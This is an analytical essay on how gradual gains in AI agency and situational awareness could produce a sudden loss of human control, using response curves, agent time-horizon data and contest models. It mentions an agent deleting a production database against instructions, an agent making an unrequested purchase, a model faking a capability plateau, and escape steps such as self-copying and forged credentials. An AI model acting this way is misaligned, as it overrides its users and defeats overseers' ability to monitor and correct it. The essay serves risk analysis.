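# How gradual growth in AI agency and self-knowledge could cause a sudden loss of control

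## How a gradual cause can have a sudden effect

In AI risk research, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Nobody knows whether it will happen, and researchers disagree about how much warning there would be. AI systems have improved fairly steadily for several years, which some people find reassuring. They reason that if systems improve gradually, dangerous abilities will arrive gradually too, and weak or clumsy versions will appear early enough for people to respond.

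A property of an AI system can rise smoothly while its consequences change abruptly. In an example that circulated in 2026, an AI system gains one IQ point every day. Its intelligence never jumps, but the system could go from outwitting people occasionally to outwitting them reliably in quite a short period, and that change would matter far more to people than its IQ score.

The suddenness in the example comes partly from how steeply success depends on intelligence and partly from how fast the intelligence grows. If the system's chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over 20 IQ points, the change takes 20 days; if it climbs over 100 points, the change takes 100 days. One point a day is also very fast growth. On the usual IQ scale, 15 points make one standard deviation among people, so the system would gain about 24 standard deviations in a year.

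### The property, the curve and the outcome

An underlying property is a feature of an AI system that comes in degrees, such as its skill at programming. An outcome is an event in the world, such as operators losing control of a system within a given year. The response curve is the function that gives the outcome, or its probability, for each level of the property. If the property at time $t$ is $x(t)$ and the response curve is $f$, then the outcome or its probability is $f(x(t))$. Even if $x(t)$ is smooth, $f$ can be arbitrarily steep.

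Two properties matter especially for loss of control. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps and adapts its actions to reach them. A program that answers a single question has very little agency. One that works through a ten-step coding task has more, and one that also notices that the fourth step failed and finds another route has more still. Situational awareness is the degree to which a system knows what it is, where it is running and what it can do. A system may know only that it is a language model, or it may also recognise when it is being tested, or know what its permissions allow and who reads its logs. A system could have much more agency than situational awareness, for example if it worked at a task for days with hardly any notion of where it was running. Each property is also more than a single quantity, so writing either one as a number $x$ is a simplification.

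If these properties come in degrees, intermediate systems should exist. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* traces many disagreements about AI safety to differing intuitions about smoothness. It gives the example of a system that has some deceptive tendencies but is still bad at deceiving. It predicts that such systems will give researchers more than one attempt at making AI safe, which is relevant to the dispute over the "first critical try".

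The outcome has degrees as well. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or consensus definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for the researchers to estimate what the disaster would cost. They placed these 12 by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and arrived at three degrees:

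- A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. One coding system wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, human extinction being the main case.

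Stix and colleagues separate deviations from loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. They classified eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict, and the cheapest cost about $30 billion. They warn that none of the boundaries is exact. Another weakness is that they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot distinguish a very expensive accident that is stopped in an afternoon from an equally expensive one that lasts for years.

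Others set a lower threshold for loss of control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), control exists at several levels, people can lose it at a minor level while keeping it at a more important one, and AI far short of superintelligence can already cause such partial losses. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it affects the shape of the response curve. The yearly number of deviations might rise gently with agency while the probability of a bounded loss of control stayed close to zero and then climbed steeply. The same events could therefore show a gradual trend if every deviation is counted, or a sudden one if only disasters are. Below, the outcome is a bounded or strict loss of control within some fixed period, and the response curve gives its probability.

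### Four meanings of "sudden"

People call at least four different things sudden, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

One way a gradual cause can have a sudden effect is through a steep but continuous curve. A small rise in the property brings a large change in the outcome, but a small enough rise still brings only a small change. *Continuity Assumptions* compares this kind of curve with a step function, which has a break, and points out that the two look the same from a distance. On a steep curve, unlike on a step function, a developer who advances in smaller increments can see the outcome begin to change and can stop.

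Smaller increments don't help when the outcome truly jumps, because the last safe system and the first unsafe one can be arbitrarily similar and still have very different outcomes. Such jumps arise most naturally in the final state of a process. If a ball on the crest of a ridge gets a slight nudge to the left or right, its position one second later depends continuously on the nudge, but it eventually comes to rest in one valley or the other. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* makes the general point that a completely continuous system can have a long-run outcome that is discontinuous in one of its parameters. The standard physical example is a nuclear pile, in which the chain reaction either dies out or sustains itself. So the question of whether AI progress is continuous may have no single answer, because it depends on which quantity one measures and how long one waits before measuring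 it.

Even in a computer model, it can be hard to tell a steep curve from a jump. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a society in which people's own competence declines as they adopt AI. Human capability remains above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 on the model's scale, but falls to 0.594 when AI capability reaches 0.85. The paper places its threshold there because the curve is steepest at that point, with a slope of 12, so a further rise of 0.01 in AI capability lowers human capability by about 0.12. The paper describes this as a sharp phase transition. But it computed the curve at 50 points, 0.01 apart, and a slope calculated from such points would be finite even if the underlying curve had a jump. The threshold also moved between 0.825 and 0.915 when the modellers varied one parameter tenfold. It appeared in every combination they tried, which gives some support for the curve's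 shape within that model, but its location is not based on measurements of any real society.

The third kind of change that people call sudden is irreversible change, which can be slow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the pathway it maps, AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy. Stix and colleagues similarly call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify, especially in advance, the moment when control is lost. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause a disaster and only a trigger is missing. The trigger might be a conflict between the system's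 goals and human intentions, or an ordinary malfunction. The disaster could then look abrupt even though the change that made it possible took years, and its timing would depend on the trigger.

The official definitions also differ on reversibility. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues observe that the coding system's wiping of the database could count as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU wording, but not under the report's.

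Last, a change can simply be fast in calendar time. The response curve may be gentle, with the property moving along it quickly. In the IQ example, a change that needs 20 points takes 20 days at one point a day and 20 months at one point a month, even though the curve is the same. Slowing development directly addresses a problem of speed. If the change is irreversible, slowing development gives more time before the point of no return but doesn't help afterwards.

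### Why "sharp" needs a yardstick

Whether a continuous curve looks steep depends on the scale it is drawn on. Almost any change looks like a step when the horizontal axis covers a century of progress, but flat when it covers a week. The choice of cost scale can also have a large effect. Stix and colleagues use a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, with $550 trillion at the top, which puts the $1.4 billion boundary at 62. On a linear scale with the same top, that boundary would be at about 0.00025, too close to zero to see on a chart.

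So a change can only be called sharp by comparison with something else. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares it with the past, measuring a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. By that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. This is a sensible way to measure how far a technology has departed from its trend, but it doesn't show whether control could be lost suddenly. A property that stays exactly on trend has no discontinuity by this measure, even if its consequences change sharply.

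For loss of control, it is more useful to compare the length of a transition with the time people need to react. The response lag is the time they need to notice a change, decide what to do and do it. A transition is sharp if it takes less time than the response lag, even if it is mathematically continuous.

Several commenters on *Continuity Assumptions* held similar views. One wrote that the difference between continuous and discontinuous change stops mattering in practice once change happens faster than your "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Another saw no practical difference between a jump and an AI system going from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The same commenter expected people to squander even a two-year transition, but thought a 30-year one would be different.

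The author disagreed about the 24 hours, arguing that a developer who controls the training run and monitors it closely can halt it partway, which nobody can do with a true jump. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody is watching, that the measurements are accurate and that the developer is willing to stop. Another commenter questioned whether the measurements would be accurate, since a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about human level. Sharpness also depends on how quickly people can respond, as well as on the machine. A team that can halt the run may respond within hours, while a legislature may need years, so the same transition could be sharp for the legislature and slow for the team.

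Measuring the change in time also avoids the argument over which scale to use for the property. The probability passes 10% on one date and 90% on a later one, and those dates are the same whether one plots the property itself, its logarithm or some other increasing function of it.

### The logistic curve and a worked example

The usual S-shaped curve for a probability that depends on a graded property is the logistic:

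$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - x_0)/s}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the threshold, the level at which the probability is 50% and changes fastest. The scale parameter $s$ sets how spread out the change is. The slope at the threshold is $1/(4s)$, so a smaller $s$ makes the curve steeper there, but the curve is continuous for any $s$ above zero.

To find out how far the property must rise for the outcome to change over, solve for the levels at which $p$ is 10% and 90%. They are $x_0 - s\ln 9$ and $x_0 + s\ln 9$. The distance between them is the transition width:

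$$w = 2s\ln 9 \approx 4.4\,s$$

If the property rises at a steady rate $r$, a transition of width $w$ lasts $w/r$. The transition is sharp when it is shorter than the response lag $L$, that is, when $w/r < L$. A narrow width, a fast rise or a slow response can each make it sharp.

We can take a rate of progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining scores on many tests into a single scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. At that rate, an outcome with a transition width of 5 points completes its transition in four months, and one with a width of 30 points takes two years. The table shows both outcomes from the early stages, when the probability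 is still tiny.

| Probability of the outcome | Width of 5 points | Width of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 6 months before the threshold | 3 years before |
| 1.2% | 4 months before | 2 years before |
| 10% | 2 months before | 1 year before |
| 50% | at the threshold | at the threshold |
| 90% | 2 months after | 1 year after |

If the response lag is six months, the 5-point transition is sharp but the 30-point one is not. People who started work when the narrow curve was at 1.2% would finish two months after the threshold, when the probability was 90%. On the wide curve, they would finish a year and a half before the threshold. If the response were a law that took three years to pass and enforce, both transitions would be sharp.

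The rate is uncertain, but not by enough to change the comparison. Epoch's 90% interval is 13 to 18 points a year, so the narrow transition would take 3.3 to 4.6 months and the wide one 20 to 28 months. A newer estimate, from September 2026 data, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Before the speed-up of April 2024, the rate was about 8 points a year, and the same two transitions would have taken roughly seven months and three and a half years. The faster rate shortened both transitions without any change in the response curve.

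The widths in points also depend on Epoch's choice of scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the index, uses a scale on which the frontier advances by about 0.6 units a year. On that scale, the widths of 5 and 30 points would be roughly 0.2 and 1.2 units, but the transitions would still take four months and two years.

Actual progress is less smooth than a trend line. In Epoch AI's data, the record among reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) jumped about six points, from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 with o1 that December, with no record in between. If the transition is 5 points wide and the threshold falls near the middle of such a jump, a single release could take an outcome from below 10% to above 90%. The index also might not show where on the curve a model is. Epoch's 90% interval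 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the entire 5-point transition.

Both widths are illustrative. Nobody has measured a transition width for loss of control, and the index is at best a stand-in for agency or situational awareness, since it summarises test scores and Epoch finds the underlying factor hard to interpret. Stix and colleagues report no consensus on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, or on how much of each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which compares the growth of AI capability with the growth of people's means of governing it, gives no universal safety threshold and no probability of catastrophe. The logistic shape is also an assumption. It is symmetrical and ends in near certainty, but a real response curve might level off at 30%, or fall again as safeguards improved. Without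 measurements, a claim that the width is small needs to identify a mechanism that would make it small.

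## Tasks that succeed only if every step does

Compounding is the simplest mechanism that could make a transition narrow. Many tasks fail if any one step fails, so a small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the chance that the whole task succeeds.

If an AI system gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the same task 90% of the time. The length of task that it completes half the time is

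$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which comes to 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long.

For a fixed number of steps $n$, the success rate $p^n$ is a continuous function of step accuracy $p$, so compounding gives a steep curve rather than a true jump. How steep the curve looks depends on the axis. Success on a 100-step task goes from 10% to 90% as step accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.9%. On a 10,000-step task, the same change happens between 99.977% and 99.999%, which looks almost vertical on an ordinary chart of accuracy. But in both cases the error rate per step has to fall by a factor of about 22, and the two curves have almost the same shape on a logarithmic chart of error rates. How sudden the change is in practice depends on how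 quickly error rates fall.

### Errors that can be repaired and errors that bunch together

The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it can also repeat failed steps without limit, it can finish even at 50% accuracy per step, taking about 200 attempts for 100 steps.

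Repeated attempts help only if the agent can tell that it has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. A programmer can rerun a failed test many times, but an AI system that sets off an alarm while copying itself out of a data centre may not get another chance. Agency includes finding another route after a failure, so a more agentic system could complete longer tasks even if its basic accuracy stayed the same.

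Whether errors are independent across steps matters just as much. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no other errors. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, yet it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks. Predicting how an agent will do on long tasks therefore requires knowing whether its errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few tasks, as well as its average accuracy.

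### What the measurements of AI agents show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long a person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50%. In METR's original analysis, Kwa and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and found that the best agents' horizon had been doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that analysis, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

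A very simple model explains these results fairly well, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ is

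$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, a 99% horizon of 52 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of about 5 seconds. The predicted 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ord considers the difference within the margin of error. He takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He warns that the pattern may not hold outside METR's tasks.

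Under this model, a task of fixed length goes from 10% to 90% success when the failure rate falls 22-fold, which takes about 4.5 halvings. At seven months per halving, the transition takes roughly 31 months, whether the task takes a person an hour or a month. If the failure rate halved twice as fast, it would take a little under 16 months. Either transition would be over before a legislature that needs three years could respond, but a company that can respond within weeks would have time to act. So compounding on its own doesn't turn steady progress at these rates into an overnight change.

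That estimate assumes that the failure rate stays constant during a task. Ord withdrew that assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a fit with one extra parameter convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The parameter, $k$, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate declines. It was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

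A declining failure rate makes agents better at long tasks than the half-life model predicts. With $k$ at 0.6, an agent would succeed 35% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 25%, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long, instead of 6%. But it would be worse at short tasks. With a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon would be about 3 seconds. Success on a fixed task would also take longer to rise from 10% to 90%, more than four years if horizons double every seven months.

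The data may not be good enough to support this correction either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall over time. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 90%. Average success is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks. If every task carried a 50% chance of failure per hour, success on two-hour tasks would be only 25%. From the averages alone, an analyst might conclude that agents become more reliable after the first hour, even though the failure rate is constant within each kind of task.

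Zhao suggests running the same agent on the same task twice and counting how often both runs succeed. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. In the example above, both probabilities are 41%. If the failure rate falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

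With this method, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. In METR's older data, the results for all five of the strongest models suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, which cover 228 tasks, the same was true for three of the five strong models on which Zhao could run the most careful version of the test, and for none of ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. It is more convincing as a criticism of the earlier conclusion than as evidence that failure rates rise.

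Other reanalyses from 2026 add to the uncertainty, especially about high reliability, which a plan that allows no mistakes depends on. As Zhao reports, Moss found that allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran an agent on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Ord notes that his new curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

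METR's data can't separate the length of a task from its difficulty, because each task has only one length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated them with a task that is trivial at every step. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between -99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the accuracy of the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without working through the problem first.

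The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better but were just as prone to this effect. The effect matters only when errors can be repaired, because the agent then becomes less reliable just when it needs to recover.

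Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in one go. With a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had the same, independent chance of error, those lengths would imply step accuracies of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

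Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look as if it is stalling when it isn't. A system with 50% accuracy per step completes a one-step task half the time. To complete tasks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, it needs accuracy of about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% per step. The gains in accuracy shrink even though the task length keeps doubling, which helps to explain how people could underestimate a growing ability to act over many steps. The researchers' task, adding numbers, is much simpler than real work, in which an agent can choose among many actions and often undo a mistake. They say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient.

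### Leaps that depend on the scoring

Researchers had an earlier version of this debate about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition was a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

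*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such leaps came from how the tasks were scored. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If accuracy per digit is $p$ and the answer has $L$ digits, the score is roughly $p^L$, the same formula as for a task with $L$ steps. If we treat each addition answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The improvement is still large, but the smallest model no longer looks incapable.

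Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they rescored the same answers with partial credit for nearly correct ones, the leaps became smooth improvements. They also ran more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option highest.

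This finding doesn't explain every leap. Berti and colleagues point to tasks, including translation from French to English, where performance jumped even when scoring gave partial credit. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, with different random starting points. Near the critical size, some networks learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trained only one network at each size could see a real leap. However, they also report a statistical study of several thousand models that found no sharp transition on any of 12 standard tests.

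Partial credit can also be misleading. In Berti and colleagues' example, a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. It gets most of the credit because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

The strict score matters most when an incomplete result is nearly worthless. A 12-character password with one wrong character doesn't work, and an AI system that copied only 95% of its parameter file to another computer might be unable to run there. Partial credit is a better measure for tasks like translation, where a result with one wrong word is still useful. Plans to escape human control probably include both kinds of step, such as writing a persuasive message, which can work without being perfect, and forging a credential, which is useless unless it passes the check.

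Even when only complete success matters, accuracy per step can give a better warning than the completion rate. Suppose an agent gets 95% of the steps in a dangerous 100-step task right. It completes the whole task only 0.6% of the time, and researchers who ran 100 trials would probably see no successes. They could easily conclude that the agent lacked the ability. If they measured accuracy per step, they could calculate that a rise to 99% would bring success in more than a third of attempts. But they would need to know which steps the task involves and whether the agent can repair its errors.

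### Plans that need several abilities at once

The same multiplication applies to a plan whose steps require different abilities. People who expect a sudden loss of control often imagine an AI system that can copy itself to other computers, persuade people, do AI research and design viruses. Each ability may be of limited use without the others, so the danger could seem to appear all at once when the system gains the last one.

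Suppose a plan needs ten abilities that all improve together. At capability level $x$, each succeeds with probability $p(x)$, which follows a logistic curve with threshold $x_0$ and scale parameter $s$. Suppose also that the outcomes at any given level are independent, so that succeeding at persuasion, for example, does not change the chance of succeeding at hacking. The plan then succeeds with probability $p(x)^{10}$.

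When each ability has a 50% chance of success, the plan has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The plan reaches 50% when each ability reaches 93%, which happens $2.6s$ above the original threshold. The table converts this gap into time, assuming each ability takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, as in the wider of the two earlier examples.

| Time since each ability reached 50% | Success at each ability | Success of the whole plan |
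|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 63% | 1% |
| 7 months | 79% | 10% |
| 14 months | 93% | 50% |
| 25 months | 99% | 90% |

The combined curve rises later than the curve for a single ability, but it is only slightly steeper. Its greatest slope is about 1.4 times as large, and it goes from 10% to 90% in about 17 months instead of 24. Adding more abilities delays the midpoint further but hardly steepens the curve, since the slope ratio can never exceed 1.47. Requiring many abilities therefore isn't enough to turn a gentle curve into something like a step.

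The larger difference is in the early part of the curve. A single ability takes $4.6s$ to rise from 1% to 50%, or 25 months in this example, whereas the plan takes only $2.1s$, or less than a year. People who don't take the plan seriously until it occasionally succeeds have less than half as much time to respond as they would with a single ability. If they tested the ten abilities separately, they would see each one reach 1% more than three years before the plan reached 50%.

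This calculation also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the plan's chance of success would follow the same curve as a single ability, with no delay and no loss of warning. Real plans would probably fall somewhere in between. There may also be several ways to reach the same goal, which would make the danger arrive earlier. With 50 independent plans, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time.

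Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses fixed levels of knowledge and control rather than smooth curves. He lists conditions that would together be sufficient for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it already has enough knowledge or acquires it quickly, it quickly turns that knowledge into enough control, and it soon uses the resulting competence harmfully. Control means the actions the system can actually carry out, given its permissions, tools and physical access. Competence isn't a separate condition, because a system has the competence to cause a catastrophe once its knowledge and control have both passed their levels.

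If the levels were exact, competence in the model would truly jump as soon as both knowledge and control had passed their levels, however slowly each had grown. In reality the levels are probably blurred, since a system with slightly less access might still succeed with slightly more luck, and competence would again follow a steep curve. Luuk's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, as he allows that a system with a great deal of control could do enormous harm with little intelligence or knowledge.

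Luuk himself uses the conditions to argue that a catastrophe would often be slow, because one slow step delays the whole process. New physical technology requires experiments, and even a superintelligent system would have to wait for their results. In his simulations, a system that always chose the most promising experiment needed 902 units of time in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that difference comes from his assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long, so the simulations illustrate his argument but don't test it. He accepts that purely digital plans could move much faster.

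### When one ability arrives last

The ten abilities are unlikely to reach the same level at the same time. If one lags, researchers can study the others while the complete plan is still impossible. For example, they could measure how persuasive AI systems are and test defences before any system could copy itself to other computers. A long enough lag also restores some of the early warning. If nine abilities are $10s$ ahead of the last, the plan's chance of success rises almost exactly as if it needed only the last ability, taking about $4.6s$ to go from 1% to 50%.

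But the leading abilities keep improving during the wait. If all ten abilities rise together, each still fails about 7% of the time when the plan's success rate reaches 50%. With the $10s$ lag, each of the nine leading abilities fails only about once in 22,000 attempts at that same success rate. People would have longer to prepare, but they would face a system that is far stronger in every ability except the lagging one.

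How useful the extra time is depends on whether anyone knows which abilities the system still lacks. Researchers may not be tracking some of the relevant abilities, and they could mistake a harmless period for evidence that the system is safe. If the missing ability is AI research, gaining it might also speed up improvement in the others.

The missing part may be permission rather than ability. Control in Luuk's sense depends partly on what people allow a system to do, and in one of his routes to catastrophe, a system already has the necessary knowledge but lacks authorisation to use some dangerous piece of equipment. After years of gradual growth in an agent's abilities, a company could supply the missing part in an afternoon by granting new permissions. Permissions are easier to restrict than skills, and Luuk recommends separate approvals for critical actions, so that no single person or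 conversation can grant the last permission needed.

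## Contests decided by a small lead

In the calculations so far, nobody opposes the AI system as it works at a task. In a real loss of control, people and the AI systems helping them would be trying to notice what the system was doing and stop it. The outcome would then depend on relative advantage, which is the difference or ratio between the two sides' abilities. An attacker who improves every year can still win less often every year if the defenders improve faster.

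Relative advantage can also pass from one side to the other while both sides change at their usual pace. Suppose attackers become 50% more capable each year and defenders 40% more capable. The attackers then gain about 7% a year on the defenders. If the defenders start with a 30% lead, they lose it in a little under four years, despite improving steadily throughout. How abrupt the consequences are depends on how much a small lead affects the outcome.

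### What a lead is worth

The best-known formula comes from chess. Each player has a rating, and a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo converts two players' ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, into player A's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so it is the same for a player rated 1,600 against one rated 1,200 as for a player rated 3,200 against one rated 2,800. The formula is the logistic curve from earlier with the rating difference as the underlying property, and its transition width is 763 points.

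Economists often use a version based on ratios:

$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m}$$

The odds that the first side wins are $(A/B)^m$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two sides' abilities or resources and $m$ sets how strongly a lead affects the odds. A side with twice the resources wins twice as often as it loses if $m$ is 1, and four times as often as it loses if $m$ is 2. The Elo formula is the same function in other units, with 400 rating points equal to a tenfold ratio when $m$ is 1.

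To raise its chance of winning from 10% to 90%, a side must multiply its relative advantage by $81^{1/m}$. The last column of the table assumes that the ratio $A/B$ doubles every year.

| Exponent $m$ | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Rise in $A/B$ needed to go from 10% to 90% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 81-fold | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 55% | 9-fold | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 72% | 55% | 7.6 months |
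| 20 | 87% | 25% | 3.8 months |
| 50 | 99% | 9% | 1.5 months |

For any finite exponent $m$, the result is a continuous curve, though it may be very steep. It becomes a jump only in the limit as $m$ goes to infinity, where the side that is ahead always wins. A high exponent doesn't guarantee a fast change. Even with $m = 10$, the attackers who gain 7% a year on the defenders would need more than six years to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning, because the defenders are improving almost as fast.

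Repetition makes a small lead count for more. A player who wins 52% of independent rounds, which corresponds to a lead of 14 Elo points, would win a best-of-1,001 series about 90% of the time. The chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 28 Elo points for the series, compared with 763 for a single round. This happens only if many rounds contribute to the result. A small lead matters less if one lucky success can decide the contest or if the side that is behind can learn from each defeat. The exponent that describes how much a lead counts would presumably differ between, say, persuasion and computer security, and nobody has measured it for a struggle over the control of AI systems.

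### Lanchester's square law

Leads can also grow during a contest. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of this during the First World War. Two forces of sizes $A$ and $B$ shoot at each other, and each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ measure quality, meaning how quickly one unit on each side destroys enemy units. The two equations imply that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays the same throughout the battle. If 1,000 units meet 900 of equal quality, $A^2 - B^2$ stays at $1{,}000^2 - 900^2 = 190{,}000$. When the smaller force reaches zero, the larger one has $\sqrt{190{,}000}$ units left, or about 436. An 11% lead is therefore enough for the larger force to destroy the smaller one and keep nearly half of its own units.

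The larger force suffers fewer losses from the start, so its proportional lead keeps growing. When the smaller force is down to 500, the larger has 663, a lead of 33%. The lead reaches 140% when the smaller force has 200 left and the larger has 480.

A gradual gain in quality can reverse the result. If the 900 units are 20% better than their opponents, they still lose, and 167 of the 1,000 survive. If they are 30% better, they win with 202 survivors. The winner changes abruptly where the two sides have equal strength, at a quality advantage of about 23%. The number of survivors changes continuously, falling to zero as the sides approach equality, but the curve is infinitely steep there. A nearly equal battle also takes longer. If each unit destroys one enemy every ten days, a battle of 1,000 against 900 lasts about 15 days, and one of 1,000 against 999 lasts 38.

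These results depend on strong assumptions. Every unit can shoot at every enemy unit, and moves to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one. Both sides commit all their units at the start. Nobody retreats, surrenders, hides or receives reinforcements, and the quality of the units never changes. If the forces meet in a narrow pass where they can only fight one against one, the 1,000 units beat the 900 with just 100 survivors.

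The model also leaves out luck. If each unit has a small random chance of destroying an enemy at every moment, the jump becomes a steep curve. By a standard approximation, a force of 1,000 would beat 967 equal units about 90% of the time, so a side a few per cent ahead would usually win, but not always.

A struggle between operators and an AI system might look nothing like this. A system hiding in a data centre wouldn't be exchanging losses with its operators, who might be able to end the struggle by cutting the power. The square law shows how a small lead can become decisive when losses weaken the losing side further, but not whether that would happen in a dispute over control.

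### Ten years or fifteen in computer chess

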